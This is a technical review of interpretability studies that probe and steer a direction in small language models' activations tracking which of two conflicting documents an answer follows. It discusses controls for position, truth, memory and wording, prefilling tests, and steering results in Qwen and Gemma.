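Zhao and colleagues also found a sign of source use that does not depend on a trained direction. When Llama3-8B answered from the passage, its states between about layers 20 and 30 were more skewed, meaning that a few entries accounted for more of the vector's size, though the vectors' overall length differed little. The same pattern appeared in Llama2-7B from about layer 17.

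The last prompt token is not an equivalent position in the two studies, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the weak scores that Assefa and Cho obtained there. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt so that the model would give short answers in a fixed format, and the state at the last prompt token therefore determined the first token of the answer. Qwen may begin with "Ireland gained independence in", and then the state at its last prompt token determines only the word "Ireland". The token "in", just before the date, would be the closest equivalent to the position Zhao and colleagues used. A strong score there would be much better evidence of prediction than a strong score on the date itself.

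Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, predicted the source from even earlier tokens. They first had the model complete a fact from memory, then stated a false version of it and repeated the opening words, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They chose false answers to which the model assigned very low probability. They counted "Japan" as use of the context and the model's earlier answer as use of memory, and discarded all other continuations.

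Linear classifiers were trained on the activations of the MLP and attention blocks, which are added to the residual stream, and not on the stream itself. These activations came from the last token of each of three parts of the prompt: the false answer ("Japan"), the repeated subject ("Elvis Presley") and the repeated relation ("is a citizen of"). All three come before the model's answer. The two outcomes were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test also used groups of relations absent from training, so a classifier trained on facts about companies and religions, for example, had to work on facts about places.

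The best accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at the relation token in layer 15. Part of this may be luck, because it is the highest result among many combinations of model, layer, activation type and token. The models usually followed the context, so Tighidet and colleagues had to discard most of those cases to balance the data, leaving about 2,000 prompts. Accuracy depended on which cases they kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points in some settings.

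The classifiers also beat chance at "Japan", before the model had read the second sentence, possibly because they detected how familiar the subject was. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects appeared more often in a large collection of training text when the models answered from memory than when they followed the context. If the state at "Japan" reflects how much the model learned about Elvis Presley in training, a classifier could use this to predict that the model will answer from memory. It would then be predicting the choice from something that influences it, before there is any sign of the choice itself.

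Control classifiers trained on the first token of the prompt scored about 50%. This shows that the opening of the name doesn't predict the source, but it doesn't rule out familiarity with the name as an explanation. The first token of a long name may be only a fragment, which gives little indication of how well the model knows the full name.

A model's familiarity with a subject would not be enough to predict which of two documents it uses, unless its memory agreed with one of them. Predicting the choice for the Irish question would require information about the documents, such as which comes first or which states its date more prominently.

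### Detecting a conflict between documents

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, examined the model's states for conflicts among supplied texts. Their dataset has 5,781 examples of six types. Three types have a correct answer:

- misinformation, where some of the texts are false
- temporal conflicts, where each text was true at a different time
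- inferential conflicts, which appear only when the reader combines several statements

The other three kinds of conflict call for a balanced summary. They involve opposing perspectives, different levels of detail, and names shared by several people or things. Yang and colleagues analysed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the most detail and repeated the main analyses on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

One experiment tested whether a model's activations reflect a conflict by pairing each example with a version in which the texts agree and training a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two apart. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal conflicts and those involving shared names became detectable earliest, while misinformation and inferential conflicts took more layers. The probes did worse when the conflict was less explicit. For news articles that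 describe the same event but select and emphasize different facts, the AUROC stayed close to chance.

However, the pairs differ in more than whether the texts conflict. Yang and colleagues usually removed the conflict by removing the texts that caused it. Temporal examples contain 2.26 texts on average, so keeping only the texts that fit one date often leaves just one. The classifier could separate many such pairs by prompt length or the number of texts. These cues are apparently not always enough, since Yang and colleagues also removed articles from the news examples, where the classifier still did little better than chance. A fairer comparison would replace the removed texts with agreeing texts of similar length.

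The form of the signal also varies between types of conflict. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the variation among states lies along its ten strongest directions. Compared with matching prompts without conflict, this share was higher for temporal conflicts and lower for conflicts involving shared names or different levels of detail. A direction fitted to one type may therefore work poorly on another. This matters for Assefa and Cho, whose examples are mostly short factual disagreements.

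Even a perfect conflict detector would not show which document the model will use. Its output for the Irish question would be the same whether the model answered 1922 or 1985.

### An average lean towards the first document

A separate analysis by Yang and colleagues concerns the source. For an example with $K$ texts, they run the model once with all the texts together and once with each text alone, and take the state at the final token of each prompt. Let $c^{(\ell)}$ be the state at layer $\ell$ with all the texts and $a_i^{(\ell)}$ the state with only text $i$. The average of the single-text states is the *neutral centre*:

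$$\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i^{(\ell)}$$

They then measure how far the combined state leans from this centre towards each text:

$$b_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{(c^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}) \cdot (a_i^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)})}{\lVert c^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert a_i^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, except that their version adds a tiny constant to each length to avoid dividing by zero. The cosine is 1 if the combined state departs from the centre exactly in the direction of text $i$, 0 if it departs at a right angle, and −1 if it departs in the opposite direction. It is not the probability that the model will use text $i$.

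For example, take two documents with $a_1 = (3, 1)$ and $a_2 = (-1, 1)$. The neutral centre is $(1, 1)$. If the combined state is $(2, 3)$, it differs from the centre by $(1, 2)$, and $a_1$ differs from the centre by $(2, 0)$. This gives

$$b_1 = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0}{\sqrt{5} \times 2} \approx 0.45$$

With two documents, the centre is the midpoint between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so $b_2$ is always $-b_1$ (here −0.45) and a single number describes the lean.

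Yang and colleagues found that the combined states lean towards the first text at every layer, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. They also estimated each text's contribution to the response from how much including it raised the probability that a separate small model assigned to that response. In Llama's responses about shared names, the first text contributed 69.0% of the total, compared with about a third if the shares were equal. Its share was smaller for conflicts in level of detail (38.4%) and perspective (35.0%), but still well above an equal share. When they shuffled the texts, the first one remained dominant.

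The lean is measured at the end of the prompt, so it is available before the answer. But its average across questions doesn't show how well it predicts which document the model will use for each one. If $b_1$ is 0.3 for every question, the average favours Document 1, but the AUROC for predicting Document 1 is 0.5 because the value is the same whichever document the model uses. If instead $b_1$ is 0.5 when the model answers from Document 1 and 0.1 when it answers from Document 2, and the two outcomes are equally common, the average is still 0.3 but the AUROC is 1. The averages that Yang and colleagues report are consistent with both cases.

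Always predicting Document 1 would not work well for Assefa and Cho's Qwen model either, since about half of its labelled answers followed Document 2.

Yang and colleagues also use the neutral centre for steering. They average the combined states and the centres over 20% of the data, giving $\bar{c}^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar{\mu}^{(\ell)}$, and calculate the direction from one to the other:

$$u^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar{\mu}^{(\ell)} - \bar{c}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar{\mu}^{(\ell)} - \bar{c}^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

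They then add $u^{(\ell)}$ to the model's states as it answers the remaining examples. Adding it at every generation step raised Llama's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. GPT-OSS-20B improved by 10 points on inferential conflicts but by less than one point on temporal conflicts. Llama's summaries also drew more evenly on the different texts.

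The method adds the same vector to every example, so these gains do not require predicting individual answers. The vector may also correct for more than document order, because the direction between the two averages would reflect other differences between the prompts. Prompts with all the texts are longer than prompts with one, and for the summarisation tasks, the single-text prompts also included an instruction to answer only from the evidence provided.

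The lean would still be worth testing as a forecast. A researcher could calculate $b_1$ for each FaithEval question before Qwen answers, then measure how well it predicts which document the answer follows. This would take three runs per question but no training labels.

### Prefilling an answer the model did not choose

*Written Once, Read Differently* suggests a direct test of whether the decision-token readout depends on the model's choice or on the text. The experimenters insert "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then ask it another question about the same subject. The two conversations differ only in the inserted token, so any difference in the model's computation comes from that token.

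The inserted answer affected the next one in all 22 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing a single direction, shared across topics, from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in every model. Removing a random direction for comparison, which the experimenters did in 19 of the models, left at least 75%. A direction at an answer token can therefore carry the answer and influence later output even when the model did not choose that answer.

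A transformer computes the same states for the same sequence of tokens, whether it generated them or someone else inserted them. A researcher can therefore *prefill* Qwen's response, meaning write the beginning of it for the model. The test would go as follows:

1. Let Qwen answer normally and record its choice, such as "Ireland gained independence in 1985".
2. Run the same prompt again with a prefilled response that has the same wording but the other document's answer, "Ireland gained independence in 1922".
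3. Project the states at the date onto the original source-choice direction, without fitting a new one.

If the readout follows the text, the projection will move to the Document 1 side. If it tracks a preference that the model formed before the date, the projection will stay on the Document 2 side. A mixture is also possible, and average projections over many questions would show how much each factor contributes. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

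| Document that Qwen chose | Prefilled answer from Document 1 | Prefilled answer from Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| Document 2 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

In this example, changing the prefilled answer from Document 1's to Document 2's raises the projection by 4 in both rows. In both columns, the projection differs by only 1 between questions where Qwen chose Document 1 and those where it chose Document 2. Most of the signal would come from the prefilled text, with a small part related to the model's preference.

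Two more conditions would help interpret the result. To confirm that the setup works, Qwen's original answer could be prefilled, which should reproduce the original projection apart from rounding errors. If the readout depends on finding matching text in one of the documents, prefilling a date that appears in neither, such as 1957, should bring the projection close to the midpoint.

A prefilled answer might also change the model's state just because the model gave it a very low probability. The researcher should therefore record the probability that Qwen gave each prefilled answer and check whether the result holds for the plausible ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* cautions that answers the model generates itself may affect its states differently. The FaithEval test would partly address that concern by comparing each prefilled answer with one that the model wrote.

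A readout that followed the text would still identify the source of the answer the user receives, but it would be less useful because a simple program can search both documents for "1985". To be worth using, the readout would have to work on answers that such a search can't attribute, such as "in the mid-eighties", and Assefa and Cho's labelling rule excludes those answers from the test.

### What would show prediction

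A test of prediction should use only states from before the two possible answers diverge. If the tokenizer splits dates into digits, "1922" and "1985" share their first two tokens, so the last suitable state is at the "9". After that, the model's input includes a digit that shows which date it chose.

The most important baseline is the model's own output probabilities. Because Qwen runs at temperature 0, comparing its probabilities for "2" and "8" right after the "9" that both dates share shows which one it will write, unless it writes a third date. A probe at that position can't improve on this, so an AUROC of 0.99 there would show only that the state contains what the model is about to output.

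Prediction becomes more interesting further back, such as at the last prompt token, when the next word will be "Ireland" in either case. Output probabilities can provide a baseline here too. The researcher adds a stem such as "Ireland gained independence in" after the prompt and calculates the probability of each full answer. For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, this is

$$\log P(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid \text{prompt}, \text{stem}, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

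The baseline score is the log probability of Document 2's answer minus that of Document 1's. If Qwen gives 1985 a probability of 0.3 and 1922 a probability of 0.2, the score is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token can only reduce it. Running each pair of documents in both orders balances this out, since each answer belongs to Document 1 in one run and Document 2 in the other.

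The researcher would then train two classifiers to predict source choice, one using only the baseline score and the other also using the projection from the last prompt token, and compare them on new questions. If the projection adds nothing, it may still be convenient, because the baseline requires an extra run and a list of possible answers, which a deployed system won't have. If the projection improves the prediction, the researcher should check whether the stem explains the improvement. Qwen might choose a different date after its own wording than after the stem, and the projection might help only by correcting for this difference.

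Sampling limits how accurate any early forecast can be. Suppose Qwen answers the same prompt 20 times at a higher temperature and follows Document 2 in 14 of the runs. The state at the last prompt token is identical in all 20 runs, so it cannot predict which runs will follow which document. At best, it can indicate a 70% chance of Document 2. A fair test at that position would check whether the readout is higher for questions where a larger share of runs follow Document 2.

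Once the sampled responses begin to differ, their states can differ too. The researcher could fit a separate direction at each distance from the answer, such as ten, five and one tokens before it, and compare the test AUROCs. If the AUROC rises well above 0.5 several tokens before the answer, the choice can be read in advance. If it stays near 0.5 until the first token that distinguishes the two answers and then jumps, the readout only identifies what the model has already written.

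## Ruling out position, truth, memory and wording

A readout could separate answers from Document 1 and Document 2 almost perfectly by tracking some property other than their source that also differs between the two groups. In FaithEval's original order, for example, an answer from Document 1 always matches the answer the benchmark treats as true, so a readout of truth would score as well as a readout of source choice. Assefa and Cho test several such explanations. Reversing the documents gives clear evidence against the truth explanation. The evidence on memory, wording and conflict is weaker, because it comes from small samples or from a signal other than the source-choice direction.

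### Truth and the order swap

The two documents in a FaithEval item differ in more than accuracy, because OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote one of them. To build *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) started from ten existing question-answering datasets. For each question, they kept the original passage and had GPT-4o invent a different answer and rewrite the passage to support it. Three crowd workers judged each item, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved, which left 150 questions from each dataset.

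"Truthful" therefore means that an answer matches the source dataset. Many of the questions make little sense without their passage (one asks who bought "the remaining 4 packages available to broadcasters"), so no general fact could answer them. A readout that seemed to track truth might instead detect GPT-4o's writing style or the model's familiarity with the original passage. Ming and colleagues note that models may have been trained on the source datasets.

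The order swap tests all of these explanations together. Suppose a readout gives low scores to answers from original passages and high scores to answers from rewritten ones. In the original order, it would rank every answer from Document 2 above every answer from Document 1, for an AUROC of 1. After the swap, the original passage is Document 2, so the same readout would rank every pair the wrong way round and its AUROC would be 0. Assefa and Cho found nothing like this reversal:

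| Model | AUROC, original order | AUROC, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.977 | 0.985 |

This rules out truth, writing style and familiarity with the passage as the main explanation. However, the training rows also came from both orders, so original and rewritten passages appeared in both groups, and averaging cancelled much of the difference between them. A harder test would fit the direction on the original order alone and score it on the swapped order. If the direction still worked, that would show that the source signal is strong enough to dominate even when truth and position coincide in training.

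### What "position-keyed" means

Assefa and Cho seem to contradict themselves about position. Their main text says that the sign of the readout follows the document the model answers from, not its original position. An appendix calls a closely related readout "position-keyed". That readout is the score from the small set of MLP neurons in their timing analysis, about 156 in all. Its averages are:

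| Order | Answers from Document 1 | Answers from Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.294 (original passage) | 5.014 (rewritten passage) |
| Swapped | −0.604 (rewritten passage) | 4.054 (original passage) |

The score changes little within each column, where the position stays the same and the type of passage changes. Averaged over the two orders, answers from Document 2 score about 5.5 higher than answers from Document 1. Answers from rewritten passages score only about 0.8 higher than answers from original ones, and some of that difference may arise because each average covers a different set of questions.

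Both of Assefa and Cho's descriptions are correct if "original position" means where FaithEval placed a passage before the swap. If the passage that gives 1985 moves from second place to first and Qwen still answers 1985, the score moves to the Document 1 side. The readout therefore depends on position but not on which passage occupies it. The same should hold for the source-choice direction, since its labels also refer to current position and its AUROC is high in both orders.

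This is no obstacle to monitoring with two documents, because the system that built the prompt knows which document it put second. It does leave open whether position decides which document Qwen uses. Assefa and Cho report that Qwen followed Document 2 in 50% of usable answers in the original order and 52% after the swap, and infer that position does not always override other factors. The rates are evidence against a strong overall preference for one position, such as the preference for the first text that Yang and colleagues found in larger models. But they don't show how Qwen treated individual questions. The rates would have stayed near 50% whether Qwen used the same position for each question after the swap or the same passage.

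If Qwen uses the passage in the same position in both orders, the question's two rows have the same label, and a direction could do well by recognising which kinds of question lead to which position. If Qwen instead gives the same answer in both orders, the label changes while the question, passages and answer stay the same. A researcher could take only these questions and count how often the readout is higher when the chosen passage comes second, which would be 50% by chance.

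### Three or more documents

An experiment with two documents can't distinguish several codes that would behave differently with three:

| What the projection tracks | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | Low | Middle | High |
| Whether the document comes last | Low | Low | High |
| Whether the document comes first | Low | High | High |

If we remove Document 3, Document 2 becomes the last document, and all three rows have "low" for Document 1 and "high" for Document 2. Assefa and Cho's results therefore fit any of the three. A monitor that applied the two-document cutoff to three documents might confuse Document 2 with Document 1, with Document 3 or with neither, depending on the code.

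Research on simpler prompts suggests that position may also become less distinct in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer questions about lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Earlier studies had found that with two or three statements, a model locates the relevant statement by its position and retrieves the answer from there. To test this on longer lists, Gur-Arieh et al. copied the residual state at the last prompt token from one prompt into another with the names and foods rearranged. The model's answer would differ depending on whether it used a copied position, a copied name or a copied direct pointer to the answer.

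With 20 statements, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many other answers there came from statements near the copied position, as though the position had blurred. The models relied more on the other two kinds of information in the middle, and the pattern held across nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the statements, one model's position information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first statement.

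These prompts contain no contradictions, and each statement is far shorter than a retrieved document, so a source-choice direction may not blur in the same way. If it does, a test of only the first and last documents would miss the blurring. Anyone extending the readout to ten documents should therefore report its accuracy for each position separately.

### Memory

Memory alone could not produce a high AUROC in both orders. If Qwen learned 1922 in training, the answer "1922" matches its memory whether the supporting passage comes first or second, so swapping the passages would reverse a readout of that match, just as it would reverse a readout of truth. Memory could still explain why Qwen's answer used one document rather than the other. It could also change the signal's strength, because a document that contradicts what the model learned adds a context-memory conflict to the conflict between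 documents.

Assefa and Cho therefore asked Qwen the questions closed-book and matched its answers against both alias lists. In 1,131 of the 1,386 usable rows (82%), Qwen gave neither document's answer. It gave the original answer in 175 rows and the false one in 34, and the remaining 46 were ambiguous. The 82% is unsurprising for a small model and questions that depend so heavily on a passage.

A model that fails to recall an answer may still know it. *Inside-Out* (2025), which compares what models know internally with what they express, reports extreme cases in which a model perfectly knows an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated samples. Assefa and Cho likewise call their test a proxy for recall, not proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

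A more sensitive test gives the model candidate answers and compares the probabilities it assigns them. *CLADE* (2026), a study of retrieval with incomplete evidence, does this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older model of similar size. For each fact about a drug, the experimenters score the true disease against four random ones. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article does not mention, the true disease gets the highest score 25.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. To correct for lucky guesses, they divide the model's lead over chance (5.1 percentage points) by the largest possible lead (80 points), and estimate that the model can recall about 6% of these facts.

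FaithEval has two candidate answers, so chance is 50%. If Qwen preferred the original answer on 60% of the 1,131 unknown rows, it would be 10 points above chance out of a possible 50, for a corrected estimate of 20%. That would suggest substantial hidden knowledge, or at least a prior preference. Some of the preference might arise because GPT-4o's invented answers are less plausible. It would still matter, because any preference Qwen has before reading the documents could affect which one it follows. The researcher could then check whether the readout works equally well on questions where Qwen gives both candidates nearly the same closed-book probability.

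### Wording

The wording of the answer might also reveal its source, for instance if GPT-4o's invented answers tend to be longer or more unusual than the originals. The order swap partly controls for this, since "1985" has the same tokens wherever its passage appears. Assefa and Cho also looked at rows where the two candidate answers are similar strings, so that a readout can rely less on wording. They say that the source-choice direction and the neuron score both still follow the chosen document, but they give no AUROC or row count, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

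Using similar answer strings also doesn't control for the text around the answer. For example, the response "Document 2 states that Ireland gained independence in 1985" gives the document's position before the date. An attention layer could carry the "2" forward to the date's tokens, so a direction fitted on those tokens might separate the groups partly by document number. Scoring only responses that don't mention a document by number would test this.

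This control also does not rule out a readout that only locates matching text, because similar dates such as 1996 and 1989 still match different documents. Prefilled answers would test for this better.

### Conflict compared with agreement

Two long documents in the prompt might produce a strong signal at the decision tokens whether or not they disagree. Assefa and Cho selected 100 questions with clear answers and compared prompts containing two contradictory documents, two copies of the same document, and one document alone. In a separate run, they replaced the second copy with a paraphrase, so that the documents agreed without being identical.

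They measured the size of the neuron score and used a paired sign test. The test counts the questions with a stronger signal under contradiction than under the control, then calculates how likely such an uneven count would be if both outcomes were equally probable.

| Questions | Contradiction vs agreement | Contradiction vs one document |
|---|---|---|
| Curated set, exact copies | $p = 1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $p = 7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
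| Curated set, paraphrases | $p = 2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $p = 7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 55 questions with neutral closed-book answers | $p = 9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $p = 1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

For the 55 neutral questions, a manual check found that Qwen's closed-book answer matched neither document. The signal was still stronger when the documents contradicted each other, so the difference does not depend on Qwen recalling one of the answers.

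The p-values don't measure how large the difference is, and they may come from few questions. If the signal were stronger under contradiction for 18 out of 18 questions, a two-sided sign test would give $2 \times (1/2)^{18} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-6}$, the value that appears twice in the table. A result of 17 out of 18 would give about $1.45 \times 10^{-4}$, and 16 out of 17 about $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. The first two rows may represent about 18 questions, though larger samples with less consistent results could give similar values. If the first two rows do represent so few questions, the smaller p-values for the neutral questions could come from the larger sample. Assefa and Cho also found no significant difference between agreement and a single document, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

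Two agreeing documents produce a weaker signal than two contradictory ones of about the same length, so document count and length are unlikely explanations. It is less clear that the neurons respond to conflict itself. When both documents give 1922, the answer appears in two positions, and a score based on the answer's position might weaken for that reason alone.

Single documents pose a different problem because they always come first. In the averages above, answers from Document 1 are much closer to zero than answers from Document 2. Part of the gap between single documents and conflicts could therefore come from including conflicts where Qwen answered from Document 2. Comparing single documents only with conflicts where it answered from Document 1 would remove this difference.

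All of these tests use the neuron score. It correlates at 0.879 with the projection onto the source-choice direction, so the two share about 77% of their variance, and the direction would probably show a similar pattern. But if a monitor reads the direction, the controls need to be run on the direction too. This would only require projecting the states from the same prompts onto it, without new training.

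### Which document won and why

A readout that passed every control would show which document the answer follows, but not why the model follows it. Qwen might choose the passage that gives 1985 because it comes later, repeats the date more often or sounds more confident. If these cues usually favour the same document, Qwen's answers won't show which cue it uses.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) created an exact version of this problem by training small, 26-million-parameter transformers on an artificial language. Each text gives an old value several times, then a new value once, and the model must report the current value. For example, a text might place Ann in Paris three times and then in Rome once. The model can find the right answer by choosing either the most recent city or the one that appears least often. The two rules agree on every training text, so the training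 data doesn't favor either.

To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang changed all but one of the old values to the new value. The example becomes Paris, Rome, Rome, Rome, where Rome is still the most recent city but Paris is now the rarest. For each model, they measured how often across 400 texts this edit raised the probability of the old value relative to the new one, as the rarity rule predicts.

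They trained three models, each with a different random seed, in each of 25 settings that varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question. All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but in 13 of the 25 settings, the share of texts that fit the rarity rule differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the three shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, while the standard error from the choice of texts was only about 0.025. A researcher who had only the first or last of these models would have drawn a confident conclusion, and testing more texts would not have revealed that the result depended on the seed.

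The result could also change within one training run. In one model, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.86 between steps 10,000 and 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Models that saw more repetitions learned to retrieve values earlier in training, and this ordering was more stable, largely holding across seeds.

Liao and Liang measured how output probabilities change after an edit to the text, not a residual direction, so their study does not show that source-choice directions vary between training runs. The two cues also always agree in their artificial language, while Qwen's training data must include texts where such cues conflict. The study is still a good reason to treat Qwen and Gemma as separate cases, and not to infer from either why models in general prefer a document. To find out which cue Qwen uses, a researcher would have to vary one cue at a time, for example by repeating the date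 in one document while keeping the document's position and length the same.

### A checklist for a new readout

A reader can judge a new source-choice readout by checking whether its developers did the following:

- Reported the AUROC separately for each document order, with labels that refer to current position.
- Compared runs in which the model gave the same answer in both orders, so that only the source's position changed.
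- Tested every position the system will use, including the middle of the list.
- Scored both candidate answers closed-book, and checked questions where neither had a clear advantage.
- Tested responses that don't name a document, and paraphrased answers that a text search can't trace.
- Ran the agreement and single-document controls on the readout itself, and reported the size of the difference and the number of questions.
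- Compared the direction with realistic alternatives as well as random ones. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) builds such controls from the difference between two real activations, after removing the part that lies along the direction under test. Its direction's margin over the best of these controls was 18-fold in Qwen, but only 2.9-fold in Llama and 2.2-fold in OLMo.
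- Repeated the tests on several independently trained models, and again after any further training of the model in use.

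## Testing whether the direction influences the answer

A source-choice direction could pass every check on that list and still have no effect on the answer. The projection at the decision tokens might only record which date the model has written, without any later computation depending on it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found directions that are largely passive in this way. They trained a probe to detect toxic text in Google's Gemma-2-2B, then traced which internal features raised the probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. Removing the features found to raise only the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token, while removing those found to raise only the next token's probability changed the token every time and barely changed the probe's score. The separation was less complete for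 a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

A model can represent toxicity without that representation affecting the next word. For example, when a harassment report quotes an abusive message, the model can detect the abuse and still write that a platform removed the message. The choice of source is more closely tied to the output, because its label comes from the answer itself. But a direction read from the answer's own tokens might still reflect that choice without influencing it. We can test this by steering, which means changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the answer switches documents.

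### The size of the push

Assefa and Cho steer by adding a multiple of the source-choice direction to the state of each token in a chosen window:

$$\tilde{h}_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \delta \, \text{RMS}(h_t^{(\ell)}) \, \hat{v}^{(\ell)}$$

The strength $\delta$ is positive to push towards Document 2 and negative to push towards Document 1. RMS is the root mean square of the state's entries, a measure of their typical size:

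$$\text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}{d}} = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This scaling keeps the push in proportion to the state, since some tokens have much longer vectors than others. As $\hat{v}$ has length one, the length of the push relative to the state is

$$\frac{|\delta| \, \text{RMS}(h)}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{|\delta|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Qwen's model card lists the width $d$ as 1,024, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 32. The strongest push Assefa and Cho use for source choice has a strength of 3, so its length is 3/32, or about 9.4%, of the state's length. For example, a state of length 64 has an RMS of 64/32 = 2, so a push of strength 3 adds a vector of length 3 × 2 = 6.

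A nine percent push can still be large along $\hat{v}$, because all of it goes in that one direction. It is three times the typical size of a single entry, and the state's natural projection onto $\hat{v}$ may be no larger than that. It is more useful to compare the push with the distance between the two groups' average projections. In the toy example, answers from Document 1 averaged −1.4 and answers from Document 2 averaged 3.6. Adding 1 would leave a typical Document 1 answer on its own side of the midpoint, and adding 5 would move it to the Document 2 average. Adding 15 would move it to a value that neither group normally reaches, so any change in the answer would be harder to interpret.

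### Where the push is applied

Assefa and Cho add the push to the state that enters layer 13, both over the last 32 tokens of the prompt and from four tokens before the start of the answer to two tokens after it. They find these positions in the model's unsteered response, so if steering changes the wording before the answer, the push may be applied to the wrong tokens.

The 32-token setting was a default in their code, and they did not compare it with alternatives. The prompt ends with the documents and then the question, so when the question is short, the window may also include the last few words of Document 2.

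The window matters because a push can affect only tokens that the model has yet to write. Suppose Document 1's answer is Spain and Document 2's is France. Once the model has written "France", steering the state at that token cannot change it to "Spain". To switch between these answers, the push must act in the part of the window before the answer. Dates that share their first digits are an exception, because a push at the "9" in "1985" could still change the next digit.

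The direction therefore has some influence at tokens before the answer, even though Assefa and Cho fitted it at the decision tokens and found that readouts from the end of the prompt were much weaker. This is good evidence that the direction does more than reflect text the model has already written. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the window produces the effect. Steering only the prompt tokens in one run and only the four tokens before the answer in another would separate their effects.

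### Results in Qwen

The steering test uses 100 held-out questions in both document orders, for a total of 200 rows. Without steering, all 200 answers have a clear source. Assefa and Cho report the following rates at the strongest settings:

| Steering | Answers from Document 2, among decided rows | Switches to Document 2 | Switches to Document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| $\delta = +3$ | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
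| $\delta = -3$ | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |
| Random directions | 51.0% to 52.3% | – | – |

The switches almost always go in the predicted direction, but many answers don't switch. Of the 97 answers that originally followed Document 1, the positive push switched 41 (42%) to Document 2. The negative push switched 35 (34%) of the 103 answers that had followed Document 2.

The rates in the table can't be calculated from the switches alone. Document 2 starts with 103 answers, so at +3 it should have $103 + 41 - 1 = 143$, or 71.5% of 200, but the table's rate is 74.7%. At −3 it should have $103 - 35 + 1 = 69$, or 34.5%, but the table's rate is 32.2%. The rates differ because they count only decided rows, and some steered answers no longer match the aliases of exactly one document. Those answers are left out of both the switches and the total.

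The reported figures imply at least 10 undecided rows at +3 and at least 17 at −3. With those minimums, 142 of the remaining 190 answers follow Document 2 at +3, and 59 of the remaining 183 do at −3. Steering at −3 therefore left at least 17 answers without a clear source, about half as many as it switched. Some of these may contain both candidates, which could help the user, while others may be hedged or garbled. Reading them would show whether steering only switches the model from one document to the other or sometimes disrupts its answer.

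Combining the two document orders also helps rule out the possibility that the push favours a particular kind of passage. If the positive push favoured the passages that GPT-4o rewrote, it would move answers towards Document 2 in the original order and towards Document 1 after the swap. Only one answer switched the opposite way, which makes this very unlikely. The combined figures don't show whether the push works equally well in both orders, since most of the 41 switches could come from one order.

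### What the random directions control for

Any sufficiently large change to the residual stream can alter a model's output. Assefa and Cho therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, made perpendicular to the source-choice direction so that they leave the projection onto $\hat{v}$ unchanged. The rate stays close to the baseline, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect.

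Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because most directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions may have little effect on the model. A harder test would use a direction that matters for some other property of the answer, such as whether it supports the original passage or the rewritten one. The control also doesn't rule out that pushing along the tested direction might directly make Document 2's answer more probable, without changing anything that resembles a choice between documents, although the push would have to do this for answers as different as names and dates.

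### Weaker results in Gemma

Steering has a much smaller effect in Gemma 3 1B. Assefa and Cho ran 240 questions in both orders and steered only during the response. In 960 outputs, presumably one for each question, order and steering sign, steering along the source-choice direction switched the answer's source 28 times, 27 of them to the expected source. Steering along a random direction switched it twice.

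Under a one-sided Fisher test, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance is $3.65 \times 10^{-7}$. The true value is probably higher, because the test treats the 960 outputs as independent when they come from only 240 questions. Even so, the 27-to-1 split would be very hard to explain by chance.

Steering also changed Gemma's wording more often than the random direction did, in 83 outputs compared with 39. More frequent rewording could produce a few of the extra switches by accident, but not all of them, because 34% of the outputs that steering changed also switched source, compared with 5% of those the random direction changed.

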